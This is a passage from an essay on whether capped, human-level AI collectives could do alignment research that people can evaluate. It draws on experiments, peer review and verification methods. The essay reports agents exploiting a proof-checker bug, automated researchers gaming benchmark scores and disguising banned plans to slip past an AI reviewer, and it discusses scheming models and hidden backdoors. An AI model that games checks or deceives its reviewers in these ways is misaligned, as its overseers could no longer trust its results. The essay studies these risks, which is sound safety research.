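If the barrier is real, reviewers would benefit, because an instance that thinks in human concepts produces work that people can in principle follow. But the barrier would limit only the formation of concepts, not speed, memory or breadth, and finding a flaw in an operating system or deceiving a reviewer relies largely on existing human ideas. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that developers might overcome the barrier by training systems to form concepts from raw sensor data and check them against the physical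 world. That would be slow, because experiments take time, but any laboratory that wanted new science from its models would have good reason to try.

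## Whether many human-level instances can exceed what people can do

Suppose the cap works and every instance in the laboratory is about as able as a good engineer. Under Premise 2, enough of them together can do what no human organisation can. Large companies already employ tens of thousands of good engineers, so matching their numbers is not enough to surpass them.

A large group of AI instances could easily put in more hours of labour than human experts. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 600 million hours over a decade. Thirty thousand instances running nonstop could match that labour in one year if they worked about 2.3 times as fast as people. Whether they can exceed what people can do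 therefore depends on how well a group of instances turns hours into results, which varies a great deal between tasks.

### How numbers add ability

The simplest gain comes from splitting a job into independent pieces, so that more workers finish it sooner. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the examples of companies that design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translating code suits a group because workers can take different files, and the old program shows how the new one should behave. Extra workers help much less with a weather simulation, because each day's weather has to be calculated from the day before.

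Specialisation helps when a job needs more knowledge than one worker has. Specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics can together design a rocket that none of them could design alone. AI instances probably gain less from this, since one model already knows something about all four fields. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with operators giving different instructions to copies of the same generalist, and that the gains often come from parallel work. They regard it as an open question whether a group of near-identical instances can get the benefits that human groups get from diversity. But developers could train a true specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and then copy it as often as the work requires.

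Operators can also have many instances attempt the same problem and keep the best result, which is useful when they cannot divide the problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail. Suppose an instance has a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard problem. Ten attempts raise the chance of a solution to about 18 per cent, and a hundred raise it to about 87 per cent. A worker who nearly always fails becomes a group that usually succeeds. But numbers do nothing if p is zero, and not much if it is tiny. If p is one in a million, all 30,000 instances together have only a 3 per cent chance.

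Attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 2 per cent is an average, and the model has a 4 per cent chance on half the problems but no chance on the other half because it lacks some necessary idea. A hundred attempts per problem will then solve about 49 per cent of the problems, and a thousand will solve barely more.

The formula gives only the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and somebody also has to recognise which one did. If a hundred instances each have a 2 per cent chance of success, they will produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty will be left with about two right answers and five wrong ones that she cannot tell apart.

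Finally, instances can share what they find more easily than people can. An engineer who discovers a useful trick has to explain it to each colleague or write it down for them to read. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can record one instance's experience and replay it to others, and that copies of the same model can pool the weight changes each makes while learning. Sharing saves a lot of repeated effort, but it reduces the benefit of having many instances search separately. Instances that read one another's work early on are likely to follow the same lead, so a hundred of them may amount to only a few independent tries.

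### What companies gain from numbers

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, has used these mechanisms to argue that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. A rocket company knows more and can do more work than any one engineer, but on each separate question it is about as good as its best specialist. A group helps even less when a task can't be divided. A company that had to win a strategy game would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that person. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a team of people from around the world who chose their moves together over the internet.

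A group can get better ideas by collecting many and keeping the best, but the gains shrink as the group grows. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten ideas will average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. Picking the best also never produces an idea that no single person could have had.

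Miles adds that a company can only use ideas that its decision-makers recognise as good. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played an excellent move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. A company of Go players would probably have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it.

AISafety.info makes a similar point, guessing that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That seems right, but the example depends on the word "average". The argument from height would be much weaker if the cap allows each instance to be as good as the best expert in a field, because the collective could then have ten thousand excellent physicists. It applies fully if the cap holds instances to the level of an ordinary professional. Einstein's achievement also depended partly on earlier work,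 such as Bernhard Riemann's geometry.

### Why a group of copies differs from a company

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why groups of AIs may outperform groups of people. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because each person can talk to only a few others. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation could have fewer layers and lose less information between them. The members might also be copies of one agent with the same goals.

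Groups of AIs can grow very quickly. Economists estimate that the computer industry now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips. Training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues think an operator could increase its number of artificial researchers about 20-fold within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. These researchers would still have to wait for experiments, as human researchers do.

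A group of AIs could be superhuman in both how much work it does and how fast it reacts. Companies get a lot of work done in a year but react slowly, because no group can answer faster than the people in it. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running far faster than a person, would not be a superintelligence. They think large enough groups would likely be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense". They leave open which tasks such groups could handle, and suggest that this may be the main question. Their reply to Miles is strong on volume, speed and coordination. It is weaker on how hard a problem the group could solve, because copying a mind that lacks an idea does not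 supply the idea. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-4 by training a new model, not by running many copies of GPT-3.

### Evidence from groups of agents

The largest test so far took place on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and react to one another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, posted problems there through agents disguised as ordinary members and watched what the others did. Their criterion for collective intelligence was that the group do better than its best member would alone, which is a much easier standard to meet than beating human organisations.

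Researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems in many subjects, on MoltBook. On their own, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. On MoltBook, at least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions got three right (8.6 per cent), while the two models alone got five (14.3 per cent) and seven (20.0 per cent). This difference is too small to tell much about how well the agents reason together.

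Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions helped other models. They removed comments that gave an answer outright and showed the rest to nine models as they tried the same 35 questions. Three models did better than before, one did the same and five did worse. Most of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and only 3.6 per cent contained correct reasoning.

On easier tasks, most posts got no reply. For 103 school-level arithmetic problems, disguised agents scattered the necessary facts across separate comments, so solving a problem required combining them. No outside agent replied to 93 of the problems. Of the 12 comments that attempted a solution, 11 were right. Of 50 posts that only asked agents to continue counting from the last number, 35 got no reply. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because they seldom interact, and that having many agents is not enough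 to produce collective intelligence.

This is good evidence against expecting a superintelligence to arise by itself in any large crowd of agents. It is weak evidence about the laboratory with 30,000 instances, because its operators would assign the problems and would not let an instance ignore its task to chat about something else.

Controlled experiments come closer to the laboratory's situation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of agent team on questions that require chaining facts together, using the same budget of reasoning text for both. In three model families, the single agents matched or outperformed the teams. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that says passing on a message can lose information about the original but cannot add any.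 An agent working from another agent's summary has at most the information in that summary, whereas a single agent still has everything it has read.

The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the main advantage of a collective, which is that instances, and therefore computing power, can be added long after a single instance has stopped benefiting from more time to think. The experiment shows that dividing a fixed amount of thought among several agents is usually not worthwhile on this kind of question. It doesn't show what happens when the group can think a thousand times as much as one agent could usefully think alone.

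Other results suggest that the form of the task matters most. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that voting among five agents reached 89 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, because a vote can correct an error before any agent builds on it. The paper leaves open when coordination beats one strong model with tools. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which adding agents made the results less consistent when the model already reasoned well step by step. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier researchers attributed the limits of larger teams to repeated work, too little diversity and growing coordination overhead.

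Together these results support a modest version of premise 2. Many instances can very probably outproduce any human organisation on work that is easy to split up or easy to check. None of these experiments shows a group of human-level instances having better ideas than the best people on a problem that can't be split up.

### Volume or quality

The proposal only works if the collective is superintelligent and its work can be evaluated, and the answer to premise 2 seems to make one of these conditions harder to meet.

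If the collective can only produce more work than people can, a skilled person could have made any one of its products and can judge it. The collective might test every known drug against every known disease, or repair all the old software in a country's hospitals. This would be very valuable, and measured by hours of work it might qualify as superintelligence. But it would be a weaker kind than most people have in mind, since the collective might never find a theory that a whole field has missed. Reviewers would also have trouble reading so much output.

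If the group also gains quality, people may be unable to judge its finished products even though they can judge every part. Suppose 30,000 instances spend a year planning how to reorganise a country's electricity supply. An engineer could follow any page of the plan, and each page might be sensible. But whether the plan works might depend on how thousands of pages fit together, and nobody could hold enough of them in mind to check.

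Miles counts it as a weakness that a company cannot use an idea too good for its managers to recognise, but the same restriction is useful for keeping a collective evaluable. If people choose among the collective's suggestions, they will only adopt those that look good to people, and will pass over the collective's equivalent of AlphaGo's surprising move. The operators can get more of those moves by letting AI instances choose, but they then have to trust the instances' judgement over their own.

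The restriction works less well over many steps. Scientists judged and accepted the results behind a modern computer chip one at a time, but no individual could design or fully check the finished chip. A collective could go through such a series of steps in months, with a human-level judge approving each choice, and still produce a result that no one person can assess.

### Results that are easier to check than to find

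The dilemma does not apply to every kind of work, because some superhuman results are easy to check. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Similarly, a collective might search for years for a Lean proof that no mathematician could have found, and a computer could still check it.

This also suits the best-of-n method, which needs a reliable way to recognise success. With a proof checker, the reviewer in the earlier example would no longer have five wrong answers mixed in with her two right ones, and the operators could run a million attempts as safely as a hundred. The tasks where many instances help most are therefore often ones where people can trust the result. This is the best reason to think a collective could be both useful and evaluable.

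A large group of agents makes many more attempts than a single agent, so it is more likely to find a proof, but also more likely to find any error in the automated proof checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, which a single agent might never have found. Others soon copied the trick, since sharing spreads an exploit as fast as a proof. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no way to stop the cheating.

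Most valuable work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a plan for the electricity supply. An engineer can measure whether a new algorithm is faster, and tests can catch many errors in a program, though not a weakness that nobody thought to test for. A new drug needs trials on patients, which may take years however quickly the collective proposed it. Even a verified proof shows only that the theorem is true, and mathematicians still have to decide whether it was worth proving. An operator who used only results that can be reliably checked could get superhuman mathematics and some superhuman engineering. In medicine, the collective could go no faster than the trials, and in policy or strategy, people would have to judge the proposals themselves or limit the collective to proposals they can understand.

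## Whether people can judge the work of a human-level instance

A collective that handed over only proofs and testable results would leave out most of what skilled people do at work. Premise 3 holds that people can judge a human-level instance's work in general, as managers judge skilled staff. But managers know a great deal about how people behave, and an instance may do a job as well as a person without being much like a person.

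### Why checking may be easier than doing

Leike's superalignment plan relied on the principle that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post from his time at OpenAI. The principle holds for many mathematical problems, and he thinks it also holds in everyday life. Football crowds can see who is playing well, though hardly any spectators could play that well themselves, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either.

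Leike's most relevant example is peer review, because it is closest to the work he wanted to automate. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, usually takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77 per cent of the time. Leike considers this very high, given that reviewing a paper takes about a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

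Agreement of 77 per cent between two NeurIPS committees is only about 15 points better than chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. At 77 per cent agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers clearly do better than chance, but a bank that approved its payment software this way would be taking a big risk. Both committees can also accept a paper that is wrong.

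Leike also lists exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He worries about work designed to pass review. A person who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would approve the training code. Reviewers often check things by trying them out, which is unsafe if a program might contain an attack. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the hidden flaw.

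He adds that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone either. This is a fair reply to anyone who distrusts AI research but trusts human research on the strength of the papers alone. However, people rarely rely on the paper alone, since they usually have good reason to think a human colleague was trying to get it right.

### Looking good and being good

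Leike made a similar case in another post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In the LessWrong discussion of it, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that if developers optimise a system to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward it for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it.

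The discussion turned this into a counting argument. There are 2^10000 possible documents of 10,000 bits, which is about the length of a long paragraph. Suppose that 2^200 of them look to a human reviewer like promising plans for aligning AI, and that 2^100 of those would work. The numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, a plan picked at random from the promising ones works with probability

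2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

which is practically zero. More careful review would help, but perhaps not enough. The same discussion includes a guess that 2^150 plans would still look promising to an expert who spent five years on each. That leaves about a quadrillion promising plans for every one that works.

Another commenter replied that the same count applies to human authors, yet their plans are not almost all worthless, because people don't pick plans at random. A researcher who is mostly trying to find the truth rarely ends up with convincing nonsense, and the same might be true of an instance that imitates honest researchers. The count is much more worrying for an instance trained to win approval. A laboratory could create the same problem without any training by having a thousand instances each write a plan and adopting the one reviewers like best. The discussion also suggested that fooling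 reviewers who take ten minutes is easier than doing good work, but that good work may soon become easier than fooling them if they take their time and well-informed critics point out holes.

Leike responded that people were unlikely to reliably reject every bad proposal unaided, but he was fairly optimistic that, with AI help, they could evaluate proposals better than they could generate them. He also noted that rejecting a lot of good work is acceptable as long as reviewers rarely accept bad work, because the system can always produce more, and a collective has plenty of labour to do so.

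Wentworth's 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that anyone who outsources work she doesn't understand can't tell an expert from a charlatan, and can't learn from failures because she doesn't notice them. He compares her to the client in a comic video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A reader reviewing the essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client who moves one step at a time can still get some value from the expert.

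The people who judge a human-level instance therefore need roughly the same training as a person who does its job. The bank's manager can tell whether the new payment software is fast, but she needs a security engineer to tell her whether it is safe, and the bank can hire one. But nobody has experience of aligning an AI much smarter than people, so every reviewer in that field is something like Wentworth's client, and limiting the instances to human level doesn't give reviewers that experience.

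### Work with a score and work without one

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether some quantity has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the hypothesis fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them, because experiments and mathematics keep correcting their mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think about the arguments, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

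One instance at the bank might do all three kinds of work in a morning. It could speed up a payment, investigate why customers abandon transfers halfway, and write a memo on whether the bank should let AI systems approve loans. The manager can time the payment and run an experiment to test its explanation for the abandoned transfers. The memo would be harder to judge, because its main claims may concern a situation the bank has never been in.

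Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and much of physics because those fields have precise formulations of the things they study, which alignment research lacks. One commenter replied that people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can come up with one, and thought that they can also recognise a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, more easily than they can invent it. Another commenter gave AES, a widely used encryption standard, as a counterexample. Designing AES may have taken only about a tenth of the effort that people had put into learning what makes a cipher secure, and nobody has yet proved AES secure.

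Both sides may be right about ciphers, because a successful attack shows that the cipher has failed. Arguments about the future often lack even that kind of evidence. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes how a debate between two well-known researchers over AI takeoff speed confused people in 2021, and warns that AI advisers may likewise make reasonable points that people can't recognize as correct.

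### Experiments with automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a research problem with a score. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers, some of them wrong, and researchers look for training methods that help the student outperform its teacher. They measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

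(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Each instance then got a workspace, a slightly different starting idea, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its methods. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the instances reached 0.97. Leike is a co-author of the technical write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), so he was by then testing a version of his own plan.

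The 0.97 score made the method look better than it was. The researchers had found the method on chat tasks, and it recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. People discovered these limits by testing the method in other settings, which is impossible for a plan that can only be tried once.

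The instances also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but realised it could run the code against tests and read off the answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Both tricks are easy to understand, which is encouraging, but we don't know how many others, if any, reviewers missed.

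In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had instances of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five instances proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean, so if a method made no progress on one benchmark, its combined score was zero. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the instances. On all ten faults, the model trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

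Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the AI method closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human one closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the instances, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

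An automated check of all 1,601 AI attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the instance resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In ten it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the AI reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, got into the top three for its fault. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so instances of the same model were both researchers and judges, and the true rate may be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that the instances weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

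These experiments show more about automatic scoring than about human judgement. Each instance had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and people could read those papers. But Chen and colleagues say there were far too many methods for a person to check by rerunning them, and the best ones were identified by their benchmark scores.

Chen and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A more direct test of premise 3 would have agents do such research and ask experts to judge it with no score to rely on. If the experts could reliably tell sound work from work that only looked sound, the premise would be much better supported. But the experimenters would need another way to know which work was sound.

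### Help from AI reviewers

Reviewers can use AI to help them evaluate difficult tasks, and Leike told Filan that scalable oversight is a set of techniques for doing this. For example, an AI critic can point out flaws, or two AI systems can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Reviewers can also split a hard judgement into easier ones and have people or AI systems make each one.

Leike reports in his post on alignment that when OpenAI tested an AI critic with human reviewers, it helped them find 50 per cent more flaws than they found unaided, although the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. This is good evidence that critics help, but it also means that the unaided reviewers missed at least a third of the flaws they could find with help. Leike suggests that they may not have been very careful, and the same is probably true of many people who review AI work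 for a living.

His team also measured the gap between the flaws a model could detect and the flaws it mentioned. The gap was small, but it didn't shrink as the models got larger, which worried him. If it stays that way, more capable critics will still leave some of the flaws they can detect out of what they tell reviewers.

Researchers can also test human reviewers by planting flaws in the work, varying the help the reviewers get, and measuring their speed and accuracy. But researchers can only plant the kinds of flaws they have thought of, so a reviewer may do well on the test and still miss a new kind of mistake.

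Carlsmith doubts that assistance can make up for a large gap in expertise. He doesn't think a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided up the job and listened to AI systems debate it. But he thinks it is substantially easier to evaluate work at the level of top human experts than work far above it. This is the best argument for capping instances at human level, because a critic then only has to help a qualified reviewer do a job she can nearly do already.

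### Unfamiliar errors and unusual persuasiveness

Even an instance that is no better at its job than its reviewer may be hard to judge, partly because its mistakes may be unlike a person's. Reviewers don't check everything. They look where people usually go wrong, and they treat detailed, consistent work as a sign of care. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob would struggle to invent such a detailed and coherent story. The alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob could invent such stories easily. Language models can, so detail and consistency are weaker evidence that their work is sound.

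An instance might also solve the hard part of a problem and then make a mistake that no trained person would. A reviewer who concentrates on the hard part, as she would with a colleague's work, will miss the mistake. Leike mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Reviewers can learn what to look for, and an engineer who has checked an instance's code for a year will know which mistakes it tends to make. But she may have to start again when the laboratory replaces the model.

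Anthropic warns that automated researchers could eventually produce an "alien science" whose ideas people would find very hard to verify. It says that in its own experiment, people could still work out what the instances had done and why. Capping instances at human level might help, but only if the cap limits how strange their work is as well as how good it is.

An instance could also be ordinary at its job but far better than people at persuasion, because a cap on one skill doesn't limit the other. If it were an average engineer but argued better than any person, it could make a bad design sound excellent.

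A persuasive instance can't change whether a program passes a test, but persuasion matters more when the reviewer has little to go on except the argument, as with the memo on loans. She could read the work without the instance's explanation, but she would then lose the help of a good explanation. A debate would give the other side an equally persuasive advocate, which only helps if arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. The simplest precaution would be to add persuasion to the skills that the cap restricts, along with deception and hacking, but an instance that explains its work clearly will often be persuasive too.

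### Deceit between equals

Capping an instance at human level stops it from outsmarting its reviewers by sheer intelligence, but people who deceive others seldom need to be cleverer than their victims. Accountants sometimes fool auditors who have the same training, because the accountant knows where the false entry is and the auditor has to look everywhere. Carlsmith makes the same point about an employer whose code reviews may be good enough to catch any bug an employee leaves in by accident, but not one he is trying to hide.

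Employers can rely on work they can't check because they usually have good reason to think that their staff aren't sabotaging them. They know their employees' histories, and the employees have reputations and jobs to lose. This kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI instance. Carlsmith suggests studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. If developers train a model on easy physics problems and it does well on moderately hard ones that they can check, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. This doesn't work with a scheming model, one that behaves well only to gain power later, because it can behave well whenever someone can check.

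Operators have some advantages over employers. They can put the same instance in the same tempting situation a hundred times and read the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the August study, one instance wrote that resubmitting an unchanged model was "just a lottery", which made its intentions plain. Such records would be much less reliable if instances learned to leave out their real reasons.

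*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even without sabotage, research by AI could look compelling yet contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for work like the bank's payment software. A security engineer can test it, ask AI critics to look for flaws and read the records of how the instance wrote it. She might still miss a well-hidden backdoor, but she would do about as well as she does with human contractors. She can probably spot careless work in the memo on loans, but she may not be able to tell whether a persuasive argument is sound.

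Carlsmith hopes that automated researchers can narrow this difference by working first on questions that experiments can settle, including how to evaluate AI work. For example, they could measure how often a debate leads human judges to the right answer on questions whose answers researchers already know. If judges got nine out of ten right, people would have some reason to trust them on questions with no known answer. How much reason would depend on how similar the two sets of questions are, which people would have to judge for themselves.

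## When correct parts add up to a correct whole

Under Premise 4, if reviewers judge every piece of the bank's payment software correctly and every piece passes, the software as a whole passes too. This is obviously right for some properties. If no file in a program contains a customer's password, the program doesn't contain one either. If none of 30,000 instances uses more than an hour of computing time, the collective uses at most 30,000 hours.

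A property of a whole is compositional when people can work it out using only facts about the parts and how they connect. A machine's weight is compositional because it is the sum of its parts' weights. Its noise is not compositional if people know only how loud each part is by itself, since two quiet parts may rattle against each other. Correctness is more like noise, but software engineers can often make it compositional by checking both what each part does and what it needs from the parts it connects to.

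### Promises that fit together

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to prove that a system can never do something forbidden. *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces the method to a proposal by Pnueli in 1985. Two components with a thousand possible states each can have up to a million states together, so a tool that checks them separately has far less to search.

For each component, a reviewer writes down an assumption about the rest of the system, and a guarantee that the component will keep as long as the assumption holds. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest rule for two components, M1 and M2, and a property P that the whole system should have:

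1. M1 guarantees P in any system where the assumption A holds.
2. M2 makes A hold, whatever happens around it.
3. Therefore M1 and M2 together guarantee P.

Suppose the bank wants to be sure that no customer pays twice for one order. Its software has a gateway, which turns customers' clicks into payment requests, and a ledger, which takes money from an account whenever a request arrives. The ledger alone can't guarantee this, because it would charge a customer twice if it received the same request twice. But one reviewer can show that the ledger never charges twice for an order if it never receives two requests with the same order number. Another reviewer, who doesn't need to know anything about accounts, can show that the gateway keeps a permanent list of the order numbers it has sent and never sends one again, however often the customer clicks. Together they have proved that nobody pays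 twice, although neither examined the combined software.

The method also shows reviewers where to look for problems. If the gateway lost its list whenever it restarted, the second reviewer could not complete her proof. If the gateway's team had promised only one request per click, each component would work as promised, but the promises would not fit together. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines a contract as an assumption paired with a promise, and one contract as at least as good as another if it assumes no more and promises no less. The bank can therefore install a new gateway without reviewing the ledger again, as long as the new gateway's contract is at least as good as the old one's. This would be useful to a laboratory whose instances rewrite components every week.

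The simple rule excludes guarantees that depend on each other. Suppose the gateway sends each request once if the ledger confirms it promptly, and the ledger confirms promptly if the gateway doesn't flood it with repeats. Both statements could be true even if the gateway floods the ledger and the ledger confirms late. Some stronger rules allow circular guarantees if neither component can be the first to break its guarantee.

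The hardest part is usually finding a good assumption. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) describes the main challenge as finding a small one automatically. A reviewer could always use a complete description of the gateway as her assumption, but that would save her no work.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the best evidence for Premise 4 because it proves a property of the whole system from properties of its parts. However, the proof covers only the specified property. For example, a proof that each customer pays once doesn't rule out payment to the wrong shop.

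### Splitting a question until a person can check each piece

Much of a collective's work would be answers and plans, which have no formal contracts. Factored cognition is the idea that people can do complex thinking in small pieces, with each person seeing only a little of the whole. Iterated amplification, which Leike's plan resembled, turns this idea into a training method.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. No single person can judge this well, and waiting to see which design works better would take years. But a person can ask several copies of an AI system to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. Each of these questions divides further, as cost does into construction, maintenance and disruption, and someone can estimate construction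 costs by finding similar projects and adjusting for differences. At every level the person sees a few short answers and decides how to combine them, including how to weigh low costs now against low costs later.

Developers then train the AI system to directly produce the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes the system a little more capable, so in the next round the person can use it for harder questions.

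Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. In one, the system learned to find where an item in a list of 64 ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find an item's place after 32 shuffles, the system can ask where the item is after 16, then where an item in that position goes after another 16. On all five problems, the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

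A simple program split the tasks in these experiments, so, as Christiano and colleagues say, the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate on deeper questions, because answering them correctly depends on getting several other answers right.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested factored cognition with human judges. In each trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Participants who had not read the review each judged one step, such as whether some quotations supported a smaller claim. Ought accepted the original claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

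Participants who saw the claim with no evidence could only guess. With the full case split into steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgements, to keep false acceptances low. With another pass mark, the method accepted nine false claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in how Ought combined their votes affected the results a lot.

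The false claims that passed show how splitting a claim into smaller ones can go wrong. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The smaller claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges accepted the case, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap because she could only answer with quotations, and no quotation shows that a link is missing. In another case, quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" suggested that a film's activists were in high school, but remarks scattered through the review suggested that they were older.

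Ought proposed simpler steps, deeper trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but had not yet tried them. The experiment was small and its subject unusually vague, so it is weak evidence about engineering. But it suggests that checking whether the steps cover the question can be as hard as checking the steps themselves.

### Long chains and votes

Even a perfect split leaves the problem of ordinary slips. If a job has s steps, each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole job is right with probability p^s. With 1,000 steps that are each right 99.9 per cent of the time, this is

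0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so a worker who makes one mistake in a thousand steps will usually spoil the job.

This formula can be too pessimistic. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that work out sales tax, points out that errors in such chains are rarely independent. If they cluster on the same hard cases, more jobs come out right than the formula predicts. Suppose each invoice takes ten steps, and each step is right 99 per cent of the time. Independent errors would spoil nearly 10 per cent of invoices, but only 1 per cent would be wrong if all the errors fell on the same invoices. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) adds that treating any error as total failure is often too harsh, because one wrong fact usually doesn't ruin a long piece of work.

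Where every step matters, operators can have several instances do each step and take a vote. Suppose three voters each err 1 per cent of the time, independently. The majority errs only when at least two of them do, and even if their wrong answers always match, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

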